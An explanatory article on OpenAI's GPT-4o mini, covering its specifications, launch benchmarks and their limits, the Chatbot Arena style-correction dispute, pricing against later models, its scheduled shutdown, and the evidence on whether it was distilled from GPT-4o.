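# GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's low-cost language model of 2024

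## What was GPT-4o mini, and how well did it perform?

GPT-4o mini is a small language model that the American company OpenAI released on 18 July 2024. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given, and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT runs on such models. OpenAI offered GPT-4o mini as a cheaper alternative to GPT-4o, the larger model it had released two months earlier, and as the successor to GPT-3.5 Turbo, its previous low-cost model. OpenAI has announced that it will switch off GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027.

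A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, on average about three quarters of an English word, and the model's maker bills by the token. The API is the paid interface through which developers' programs send text to a model and receive its answers. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare models.

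### The model and its place in ChatGPT

GPT-4o mini took in text and images and wrote text. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), its context window (the amount of text it could consider at once) held 128,000 tokens, or about 96,000 English words. A single answer could be up to 16,000 tokens long. Its knowledge stopped at October 2023. It shared a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o. This tokenizer needed fewer tokens for languages other than English, which made them cheaper to process. OpenAI charged developers 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. It did not disclose the number of parameters.

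In the announcement, OpenAI also promised support for audio and video "in the future". It later released separate models for audio, such as GPT-4o mini Realtime for live speech, while the July 2024 model continued to handle text and images.

OpenAI intended GPT-4o mini for high-volume work, such as programs that call a model many times in a row or in parallel, programs that give it a whole code base or a long conversation, and customer-service chatbots that have to answer quickly. For safety, OpenAI relied largely on its work on GPT-4o. More than 70 outside experts had tested the larger model, and OpenAI applied what it learned from them to both models. GPT-4o mini was also OpenAI's first API model trained with the instruction hierarchy, a method meant to make it harder to manipulate.

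GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT on launch day for Free, Plus and Team users, and a week later for Enterprise customers. Developers could still use GPT-3.5 Turbo through the API.

Free ChatGPT users normally began a session with GPT-4o and switched to GPT-4o mini when they used up their GPT-4o allowance. They had had limited access to GPT-4o since May 2024, and in July GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-3.5 as the model they dropped to, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI just took the shackles off the free version of ChatGPT* (2024) reported from OpenAI's help page. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* use the word "fallback" for the same role when they describe its successor. Press reports have sometimes called GPT-4o mini the default model for free users, which is misleading. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Switches Default Model to GPT-4.1 Mini for All Users* (2025) did so when the model's time in ChatGPT ended.

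In *New limitation for ChatGPT (free tier)?*, a thread on the It's FOSS forum, a user quoted the help page's promise of an invitation to continue with GPT-4o mini and complained that ChatGPT had shown only a message to try again later. OpenAI's notes mention people who used ChatGPT without logging in among those who received an updated GPT-4o mini on 5 November 2024. It may well have been their ordinary model rather than a fallback, though the note on the update does not cover this.

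### The launch benchmarks

OpenAI compared GPT-4o mini with two rival small models, Google's Gemini Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, and reported the results as percentages.

| Benchmark | What it asks | GPT-4o mini | Gemini Flash | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects | 82.0 | 77.9 | 73.8 |
| MGSM | Grade-school word problems in arithmetic, translated into ten languages | 87.0 | 75.5 | 71.7 |
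| HumanEval | 164 short Python functions to write from a description, which a program then runs and checks | 87.2 | 71.5 | 75.9 |
| MMMU | University-level questions that depend on an image, such as a chart or a diagram | 59.4 | 56.1 | 50.2 |

GPT-4o mini led on all four. Its largest lead was in programming, where it scored 11.3 points above Claude Haiku and 15.7 above Gemini Flash. Its smallest was 3.3 points over Gemini Flash on questions with images. Xataka On's *GPT-4o Mini Is Now Available on ChatGPT for Free* lists MMLU scores of 70 for GPT-3.5, the model GPT-4o mini replaced, and 88.7 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini's MMLU score was closer to GPT-4o's.

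OpenAI explains in a footnote that it ran GPT-4o mini through its own published testing code, with the standard system message of its API (the instructions that come before the user's text). For each rival, it took the highest of up to three figures: the one its developer had reported, the one on HELM, a public leaderboard run at Stanford University, and the one OpenAI got by running its own code. This rule appears to favor the rivals, but it also means that a row of the table can mix results from different test conditions, since the three sources may not have used the same prompts or shown the model the same number of worked examples. Such differences alone can change a score by a few points.

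OpenAI may also not have applied its rule strictly. Xataka On gives MMLU scores of 78.9 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 75.2 for Claude 3 Haiku, each at least a point above OpenAI's figure. Digital Trends, citing the testing firm Artificial Analysis, put GPT-4o mini's leads at 3 and 7 points, which fits those higher scores and not the leads of 4.1 and 8.2 in OpenAI's table. If the higher scores came from the rivals themselves, OpenAI should have used them under its rule. The discrepancy changes the size of GPT-4o mini's lead but not the order of the three models.

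Chance also affects the scores, especially on tests with few questions. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance hardly changes the score. HumanEval has only 164, each worth 0.6 points, but GPT-4o mini's lead over Claude Haiku there is about 18 or 19 questions, which chance would not easily produce. Its 3.3-point lead over Gemini Flash on MMMU is weaker evidence, because each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points if OpenAI used the 900-question set that developers usually report.

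The table shows only that in July 2024 GPT-4o mini answered more of these questions correctly than two other cheap models did. MMLU, HumanEval and MGSM had all been public before October 2023, so any of the three models may have trained on their questions, which can raise a model's score. All four tests also consist of short, self-contained tasks with checkable answers. Much of what people ask of a chatbot has no such answer, and much of what developers build needs a model to keep to a task over many steps. OpenAI did report that two early customers, the expenses company Ramp and the email company Superhuman, found the model much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at extracting data from receipts and at drafting replies to email, but it gave no figures for either.

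### The Chatbot Arena ranking

OpenAI also claimed in its announcement that GPT-4o mini "currently outperforms GPT-4 on chat preferences" on the leaderboard of LMSYS, a research group with roots at the University of California, Berkeley. This claim caused an argument. LMSYS ranked models using votes from Chatbot Arena, its website where visitors typed any question, received answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. Because voting required no answer key, the Arena could cover the open-ended requests that MMLU leaves out, but it measured which answers visitors liked, and those may differ from the correct ones.

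A footnote narrows the claim. The model that had competed in the Arena by launch day was "an earlier version" of GPT-4o mini, and the GPT-4 it beat was the January 2024 preview of GPT-4 Turbo. That preview ranked lowest of the three GPT-4 Turbo versions in LMSYS's table the month after launch.

Testing unreleased versions in the Arena later became controversial. In 2025 Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog on language models, described how Meta's Llama 4 had reached the top with a model that differed from the one Meta released. He wrote that this drew attention to the Arena's practice of letting companies preview models anonymously. OpenAI had at least disclosed that its test version differed from the release, and the difference mattered little because the released GPT-4o mini soon earned a high rank too.

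People disputed that rank. EEWorld, a Chinese electronics trade site, recalled that GPT-4o mini had once tied for first place with the full GPT-4o, which users found hard to reconcile with their own experience of the smaller model. By late August it shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger Anthropic model that many users thought was clearly better.

In *Does style matter?*, published on 28 August 2024, LMSYS addressed users' questions about why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. It concluded that the style of the models' answers had a lot to do with it. Voters tend to favour long answers with headings, bullet points and bold type, so a model that writes this way can win votes that it would not have won on content alone.

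To separate the two, LMSYS extended the statistical model behind its ranking. In the ordinary version, known as a Bradley–Terry model, each language model has a single strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, the chance that a voter prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),

and LMSYS looks for the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. The extended version adds terms for style. For length, it takes the difference between the two answers' token counts, divides it by their sum and rescales the result. Dividing by the sum keeps the measure proportional: 500 tokens against 520 is almost no difference, while 20 against 40 is a large one, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. Counts of headings, lists and bold passages get the same treatment. The regression then estimates how much each feature sways voters, and what remains in *a* and *b* is strength with the effect of these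 features taken out.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. Between two equally strong models, a difference of one unit on the rescaled length measure raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. This effect is modest in any one vote, but over thousands of votes between closely matched models it is enough to reorder a leaderboard.

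The table below gives ranks before and after the correction, for all questions and for a subset that LMSYS classified as hard. Models tie when the votes don't show which is better.

| Model | All questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 11 → 9 | 9 → 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview (January 2024) | 17 → 13 | 15 → 13 |
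| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The critics were right to a considerable extent. GPT-4o mini lost five places overall and seven on hard questions, where a small model's limits should show most. Formatting seems to have helped it more than it helped most models. Correcting for length alone moved it from sixth to eighth overall, while correcting for formatting alone moved it to eleventh. It still fell less than Grok-2 mini, the small model from Elon Musk's xAI.

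After the correction, GPT-4o mini still ranked above the January preview of GPT-4 Turbo on both lists, so OpenAI's claim, as narrowed by its footnote, was still true. It no longer ranked above the April version, which readers who saw only the phrase "outperforms GPT-4" might have assumed it beat.

Eleventh place should not be taken as the model's true rank either. LMSYS pointed out that its analysis was observational and that length can go together with quality. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, makes an answer longer and may also make it better, in which case a correction for length takes away some credit the model had earned. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials to measure these effects properly. Until someone does that for this model, the fair reading is that presentation contributed a good deal to its early rank, but that it was still competitive with a GPT-4 model from early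 2024.

### Later tests of its coding

GPT-4o mini scored much lower on an independent coding test than on HumanEval. In January 2025, Willison (2025) relayed results from the polyglot benchmark of Aider, a programming assistant. The benchmark uses exercises in six programming languages, chosen because models find them difficult, and the model must submit its solutions as working edits to files. GPT-4o mini solved 4%. Codestral 25.01, a coding model from the French company Mistral, solved 11%, and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, a freely downloadable model from China's Alibaba, solved 16%. OpenAI's o1, a far more expensive model, solved 62%. The comparison with Codestral and Qwen is a little unfair because both are small models specialized in code, while GPT-4o mini is a general-purpose model. Still, the drop from 87% on HumanEval to 4% here shows that tests of short Python functions are a poor guide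 to performance on harder programming work.

Copilot Arena gave a similar result. It applies the Arena's method to code by showing programmers two completions in their editor and having them pick one. An old copy of the leaderboard on LMArena, the later name of the LMSYS site, puts GPT-4o mini in 13th place with a score of 943. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1,012, and a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash newer than the one in OpenAI's launch table scored 977. On the Arena's scale, a 34-point gap means that programmers would choose Gemini Flash's completion about 55 times in 100. The gap is small, but it reverses the order OpenAI reported at launch. Both tests show that GPT-4o mini had fallen behind other small models in coding within months of its release, but they predate the small models of late 2026, so they don't show how large the gap has become since.

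### Replacement and shutdown

GPT-4o mini was available in ChatGPT for ten months. On 14 May 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-4.1 mini, both in the model menu for paying users and as the fallback for free users who had reached their GPT-4o limit. OpenAI described GPT-4.1 mini as a significant improvement in following instructions, coding and overall intelligence.

GPT-4o mini stayed available in the API for much longer. Developers often build a product around one model and then leave it alone, and OpenAI kept the version of 18 July 2024 available to them. On 14 October 2026 it announced that this version would shut down on 14 January 2027, along with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own examples, will stop working on the same day. The model will have been on sale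 for just under thirty months. GPT-5 mini, a successor released in August 2025, is due to leave the API sooner, on 11 December 2026.

The notice period is three months. On the same page, OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and reserves three for specialized variants and image models. GPT-5 mini got six months, from 11 June to 11 December. The policy allows a faster timeline if safety or compliance requires it, but OpenAI's notice cites neither concern and gives no other reason. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), based on a check of the page the day after the notice, remarks on both the short period and the missing reason. The speech model tts-1 also got little more than three months, from 1 October to 6 January.

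The shutdown may be part of a general retirement of old models. OpenAI is winding down its self-service fine-tuning, and the last customers will lose the ability to start new training jobs on 6 January 2027, eight days before the shutdown. OpenAI has not said the two are connected.

The missing three months matter to developers because, as Digital Matters warned, many website plugins and automated workflows from 2024 and 2025 still call GPT-4o mini, sometimes through a database setting that nobody has looked at since. The replacement, GPT-6 Luna, is a reasoning model, which by default works through a problem before it answers. This can slow responses, raise the bill despite a lower price per token, and break older code that relies on the model to call other software. The last weeks before the deadline include Christmas and New Year. On 4 December 2026, Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines,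 December 15 to January 22* (2026) still listed the January shutdown. OpenAI says its sales team may in some cases arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date for customers who cannot move in time.

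## How cheap was it, and what part did it play in the fall of token prices?

OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini in July 2024 at a list price (the published price before discounts) of 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. The list price was the same in September 2026. At launch, OpenAI described the model as "more than 60% cheaper" than GPT-3.5 Turbo and said its cost per token was 99% lower than that of text-davinci-003, a less capable model from 2022.

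### The two price claims

The comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo is correct. OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists that model at 50 cents per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. GPT-4o mini is therefore 70% cheaper for input and 60% cheaper for output. Every job includes some input, so the total saving is always above 60%.

The 99% figure is harder to check because OpenAI no longer lists text-davinci-003. The research group Epoch AI, in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), gives a price of $20 per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 of November 2022, the generation that included text-davinci-003. Compared with $20 for both input and output, GPT-4o mini was 99.25% cheaper for input and 97% cheaper for output. The combined saving rounds to 99% if output makes up no more than a third of the tokens. That covers most tasks with more input than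 output, but a program that produced long texts from short prompts would have saved closer to 97%.

Suppose a company uses a model to answer 10,000 customer emails. Each request has 1,000 tokens of input (the email and the company's instructions, about 750 words), and each reply is 200 tokens. The job uses 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens.

| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Cost of the job |
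|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (2022) | $20.00 | $20.00 | $240.00 |
| GPT-4o at launch (May 2024) | $5.00 | $15.00 | $80.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $0.50 | $1.50 | $8.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15 | $0.60 | $2.70 |

A job that cost $2.70 at GPT-4o mini's list price would have cost about three times as much with GPT-3.5 Turbo and about thirty times as much with GPT-4o at its launch price. A company that could wait up to a day for its answers paid half the list price, or $1.35. A fine-tuned version cost twice the list price to run, plus $3 per million training tokens.

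Extra features such as web search could easily cost more than the tokens. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 web searches and, with GPT-4o mini, bills the content of each search as a fixed 8,000 input tokens. One search per email would add $112 to the $2.70.

### Images

GPT-4o mini offered no saving on images. OpenAI's *Images and vision* guide explains that the company converts each image into tokens and bills them as input. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, it scales a detailed image so that its shortest side is 768 pixels, counts the 512-pixel squares needed to cover it, and adds a fixed number of tokens per square to a base amount. GPT-4o uses a base of 85 tokens plus 170 per square, while GPT-4o mini uses 2,833 plus 5,667 per square.

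An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels counts as 765 tokens on GPT-4o and 25,501 on GPT-4o mini. At launch prices, both come to 0.38 cents. The token counts differ by a factor of 33, as did the two models' input prices in July 2024, so OpenAI apparently set the counts to make an image cost the same on either model.

In August 2024, OpenAI halved GPT-4o's input price but did not change how many tokens GPT-4o mini counted for an image, so an image then cost twice as much on GPT-4o mini. Strathweb's *How GPT-4o-mini can be simultaneously 20x cheaper and 2x more expensive* (2024), a post on a programming blog, calculated that 10,000 images would cost $19.13 on GPT-4o and $38.25 on GPT-4o mini. It still recommended GPT-4o mini as the default, with a warning about images.

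OpenAI dropped this scheme in its later small models. GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025, uses about 2,500 tokens for the same image. That costs 0.025 cents, a fifteenth of the price on GPT-4o mini.

### The price cuts of 2024

Prices were falling well before GPT-4o mini came out in July 2024. In March, Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku at a blended price of 50 cents per million tokens, according to Epoch AI, whose figures fit a mix of three input tokens to one output token. On the same basis, GPT-3.5 Turbo cost 75 cents and GPT-4o mini would cost 26. In May, OpenAI launched GPT-4o at half the price of GPT-4 Turbo. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), an economic study of token prices, records that the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market the same month with DeepSeek-V2 at 14 cents per million input tokens. That was a cent below GPT-4o mini's input price.

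Cheaper models were already on the market when GPT-4o mini appeared. Epoch AI lists small models with freely downloadable weights at 13 to 15 cents, blended, in the spring and early summer of 2024. But GPT-4o mini lowered the price of a higher level of performance. Before July, the cheapest model in Epoch AI's data that matched GPT-4 Turbo in the Chatbot Arena was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, at $2.19. GPT-4o mini did so for 26 cents, about an eighth as much. Its Arena score owed something to style, but the pattern was the same in mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini equaled GPT-4o, which cost $7.50.

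GPT-4o mini held these records for about two months, until a new version of Gemini 1.5 Flash reached the same levels for 13 cents in September. It never held the record on some other tests. On MMLU, for example, no model priced under a dollar matched the original GPT-4 until Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, at 18 cents.

Two large cuts followed in August 2024. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o from $5 and $15 to $2.50 and $10, and Google reduced Gemini 1.5 Flash by about 75%. The newsletter article *Higher Performance, Lower Prices* gives Google's new prices as 15 and 60 cents, the same as GPT-4o mini's, with half off for prompts under 128,000 tokens. For ordinary requests, then, Google was now charging exactly half of OpenAI's price. A cut of about 75% implies that it had been charging roughly twice OpenAI's price before. (Epoch AI's table gives Gemini 1.5 Flash a price of 13 cents from May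 2024, which matches the price after the cut and so makes Google look cheaper in the spring than it was.)

There is little direct evidence that GPT-4o mini forced Google to cut its prices, though the timing and the models' competitive positions fit that explanation. At the time of the cut, GPT-4o mini ranked third in the Arena and Gemini 1.5 Flash eighteenth. The newsletter introduces Google's cut with the words "Not to be outdone", but that is its own interpretation and refers to OpenAI's price cut for GPT-4o. It cites no statement from Google. It also mentions new efficiencies as a reason for falling prices, and those could have led Google to cut in any case.

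The newsletter also reports a 46% cut in DeepSeek-V2's price since a release "in late July", which would be after GPT-4o mini's launch. This conflicts with Du, who lists the model at 14 cents in May. The newsletter may be referring to a later version, but if Du's price is right, DeepSeek can't have been responding to GPT-4o mini.

Du looked for a turning point in the prices with a Chow test, which checks whether separate trends before and after a given date fit the data much better than a single trend. The evidence was strongest for a break on 1 May 2024 (F = 5.74, p = 0.005). It was slightly weaker for 1 July (F = 5.29, p = 0.008), a date Du links to GPT-4o mini. Du concludes that competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices, and names the DeepSeek price war and the GPT-4o mini launch as catalysts.

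The test can't support so strong a claim. A launch on 18 July did not cause a break in May, and with only 60 prices over six years, breaks two months apart are probably the same break. Du also tried every candidate date and kept the best, but the usual p-values assume a date chosen in advance, so they overstate the evidence. Prices seem to have fallen faster from about the middle of 2024. GPT-4o mini was part of that change and may have hastened Google's cut, but the price competition had already begun.

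### OpenAI's cheapest models since then

The next table shows what it would cost to process the same 10,000 emails with the small models OpenAI has released since, at list prices and assuming the same number of tokens.

| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15 | $0.60 | $2.70 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $0.10 | $0.40 | $1.80 |
| GPT-5 nano | $0.05 | $0.40 | $1.30 |
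| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 | $1.25 | $4.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, before 30 July 2026 | $1.00 | $6.00 | $22.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after 30 July 2026 | $0.20 | $1.20 | $4.40 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $2.00 |

The price of OpenAI's small models fell through 2025, when GPT-5 nano cost less than half as much as GPT-4o mini, but rose again in 2026. GPT-5.4 nano cost more than three times as much as GPT-5 nano, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models, at first cost more than GPT-3.5 Turbo had.

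OpenAI then cut Luna's price by 80%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits more efficient models and serving software, partly the work of GPT-5.6 Sol, the family's largest model. Sol cut serving costs by 20% by rewriting low-level code, and its experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient. Together, those gains explain a cost reduction of at most about 30%. OpenAI gives no figures for the rest, so a thinner profit margin may also have played a part.

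Competition is another likely motive. Willison (2026) noted in a blog post on the cut that Luna's input price had dropped from matching that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to a fifth of it, and that Luna had also become cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Willison moved a demonstration site from Google's model to Luna the same day.

GPT-6 Luna, the recommended replacement, cost 10 cents per million tokens for input and 50 cents for output in September 2026, according to a later copy of OpenAI's price page. The email job costs 26% less on it than on GPT-4o mini, a small change by the standards of this market. Programs that send the same long instructions with every request save more, because OpenAI charges only 1 cent per million tokens for input it has recently processed and stored, compared with 7.5 cents on GPT-4o mini.

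Performance changed far more than price. GPT-4o mini is not on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest models to reach 50% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, which suggests it scored below that mark. GPT-5.6 Luna can score 75%.

### What the same performance costs

A list price doesn't measure the quality of the tokens, so economists use a quality-adjusted price, which is the lowest cost of reaching a fixed level of performance with any model. The two prices can move very differently. GPT-4o mini's list price was the same in 2026 as in 2024, but within months of its launch developers could buy the same performance in mathematics elsewhere for half as much.

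In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compared two ways of measuring the change in AI prices over 2025 and 2026, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Prices fell by about 10% a year when Zhu tracked the same products from month to month, as statistical agencies usually do, and by about 52% a year after adjusting for performance.

Other researchers have found much faster falls. In *The Price of Progress* (2025, revised March 2026), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks on different models. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Roodman and Bye estimated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Their article summarizes Roodman's longer Epoch AI report, *The plunging price of thought*.

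| Study | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2025) | Tokens from the cheapest model that reaches a given score | 9 to 900 times |
| Roodman and Bye | A benchmark question, at a given score | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark, at a given score | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | Tokens across the whole market, at a given level of capability | 2.1 times |
| Du | Input tokens within a price tier, whatever their quality | 1.2 to 1.9 times |

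Epoch AI's 2025 range is so wide because it measured each benchmark and performance level separately. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions, for instance, fell 40-fold per year. The fastest falls were also the most recent, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last. It also compared prices per token without counting how many tokens each model needs, which makes models that write a lot look cheaper than they are.

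Gundlach and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token. They then estimated how fast that cost fell between April 2024 and November 2025 for models of equal performance, including only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming repairs, they estimated a factor of 4.7 a year, but they had only 13 data points and the result is compatible with no fall at all.

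To find out how much of this came from better algorithms, they looked at models with downloadable weights. Any company can host these, so competition keeps the price close to the cost of running them. After adjusting for hardware prices, which fell about 30% a year, they were left with a factor of roughly 3. This factor covers every technical improvement other than hardware, including better training data and distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. The result depends on counting only the best-value models. With all downloadable models included, the hardware-adjusted cost on GPQA Diamond did not fall.

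Roodman and Bye's factor of 13 is an average over performance levels of different ages. The price of a level falls by a factor of 75 a year when the level is new, but by only 4.7 a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability only until competitors catch up. This helps explain why Epoch AI found falls by factors of several hundred for some levels in 2025. It also suggests that older, simpler abilities, like those GPT-4o mini offered, are now getting cheaper more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the cost of the highest scores fell by a factor of 31 a year and that of the lowest by only 1.7. Nils Lehr, a reader, commented on Roodman and Bye's article that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so part of the fall may be a subsidy from investors.

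Du's figures are lower because Du did not adjust for quality. Du sorted models into tiers by input price and fitted an exponential decline to each. The price halved every 1.10 years for models under 50 cents, which include GPT-4o mini, every 1.55 years for those between 50 cents and $5, and every 3.59 years for the most expensive. The curves fit poorly, explaining 19%, 31% and 3% of the variation, respectively. Sorting by price also hides part of the fall, since a model that becomes much cheaper moves into another tier.

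Zhu's estimate is probably lower than the benchmark studies' because it covers the whole market, not only the best offers. It is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu left out those whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated yearly fall shifted by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the original 0.73.

### Reasoning models and the real bill

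Reasoning models complicate the picture further, because providers bill the hidden working behind each answer as output. Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens faster than the price per token fell. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. They cite the extreme case of OpenAI's o3, which cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

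Reasoning can also raise the bill for a cheap model. The $2 estimate for GPT-6 Luna, a reasoning model, assumes that it writes only the email replies. If it also wrote 140 tokens of reasoning per email, about 105 words, the job would cost $2.70, the same as with GPT-4o mini. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning per email, it would cost $7, nearly as much as with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

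## Was it distilled from GPT-4o?

OpenAI has not disclosed how it made GPT-4o mini. A common guess is that OpenAI distilled it from GPT-4o, meaning that it trained the smaller model on the larger one's outputs. The guess is plausible, but the public evidence for it is circumstantial.

The launch announcement does not mention a teacher model, and it gives no parameter count or training recipe. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that mainly collect personal information out of the training data. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. The announcement lists eight leads, including Jacob Menick, Kevin Lu and Shengjia Zhao, and refers to GPT-4o's credits page for the other contributors.

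### How distillation works

A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, and repeats the process for the next token. In ordinary training, it reads real text and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, added a second target. The teacher reads the same text, and the student also learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to all the possible next tokens. Training minimizes this quantity, the loss:

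(1 − λ) × cross-entropy with the true token + λT² × KL divergence from teacher to student at temperature T

The cross-entropy is −ln *q*, where *q* is the student's probability for the token that came next. The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over every possible next token, where *p* is the teacher's probability for that token and *q* is the student's. It is zero when their probabilities are identical. Hinton and colleagues used a cross-entropy for this part too, which differs from the KL divergence only by a constant and so trains the student in the same way. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the teacher gets.

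The temperature T flattens both models' probabilities before they are compared. A model computes a score *z* for each token and makes the probabilities proportional to e^(*z*/T). At T = 1 these are its normal probabilities, and at higher temperatures unlikely tokens count for more. A high temperature also weakens the teacher's influence on the student by a factor of about T², so the formula multiplies by T² to restore it.

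Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, the text so far is "The vet examined the", and the next word is "dog".

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Teacher at T = 2 | Student at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 76% | 44% | 57% | 40% |
| cat | 19% | 44% | 29% | 40% |
| car | 5% | 11% | 14% | 20% |

The cross-entropy is −ln 0.44, or 0.81. The KL divergence at T = 2 is 0.06, which becomes 0.24 after multiplying by T² = 4. With λ = 0.8, the loss is 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.35. If the student matched the teacher exactly, the KL divergence would be zero and the loss would fall to 0.05.

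The true token shows only that "dog" was right. The teacher's probabilities also show that "cat" would have been sensible here and "car" strange, which the student would otherwise have to learn from many other sentences. Hinton and colleagues demonstrated the effect on handwritten digits. A small network made 146 errors on the test images, but only 74 when it also learned to match the probabilities of a large network, which made 67. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single setting, the student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had shown how much each looked like a 3.

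Distillation can also mean training the student on text that the teacher wrote. The student is then given only one token at each position, so in the example it would need many versions of the sentence to learn that the teacher considers "dog" four times as likely as "cat". But this method works with any tokenizer, anyone with access to the teacher's API can use it, and bad answers can be discarded before training. If OpenAI did distill GPT-4o mini, it could have used either method or both.

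### The evidence for GPT-4o as the teacher

The name is weak evidence of distillation, since OpenAI would have wanted to present the small model as part of its newest product line however it was trained. The contributors add little evidence, because a team that had just finished GPT-4o would naturally reuse its code, data and staff for a smaller model, whether or not it used GPT-4o as a teacher.

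The shared tokenizer matters more, because the simple form of probability matching requires both models to have the same vocabulary. OpenAI could have compared the probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini token by token without conversion. But it also had an ordinary reason to reuse the tokenizer, because the tokenizer made non-English text cheaper to process.

The remaining evidence is the model's scores. GPT-4o mini came within seven points of GPT-4o on MMLU, at one thirty-third of GPT-4o's launch price for input. Distillation could explain this, but so could at least four other things.

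OpenAI may have trained a small model for longer. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, although about 20 per parameter would make the best use of a fixed training budget. The extra training is expensive, but the savings from running a small model can outweigh it when millions of people use the model. Or OpenAI may have used a sparse architecture, also called a mixture of experts, which can store a lot in its many parameters but is cheap to run because it uses only some of them for each token. OpenAI may also have accepted a thin profit margin, in which case the model was larger than its low price suggests.

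The fourth alternative, better training data, is hard to separate from distillation. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a comment on the launch that "the models have to first get larger before they can get smaller". In the passage Willison quoted, he explained that ordinary web text mixes demonstrations of thinking with facts to memorize, and that large models are needed to rewrite it into better training material. Each model would help prepare the data for the next. Karpathy was describing the field, though, not how OpenAI had made this model. The Decoder's *AI models might need to scale down to scale up again* called GPT-4o mini the latest example of the trend toward small models. If GPT-4o did rewrite some of the training text, that would count as distillation in the loose sense, but an older model such as GPT-4 Turbo could have done this instead.

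Karpathy expected models trained in this way to reason well but remember fewer facts. GPT-4o mini fits that description. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, from national capitals to the research of little-known computer scientists. GPT-4o mini scored 55.4%, below the 62.2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model it replaced, although GPT-4o mini was 12 points ahead on MMLU. Distillation, rewritten data and long training on well-filtered text could each produce this result.

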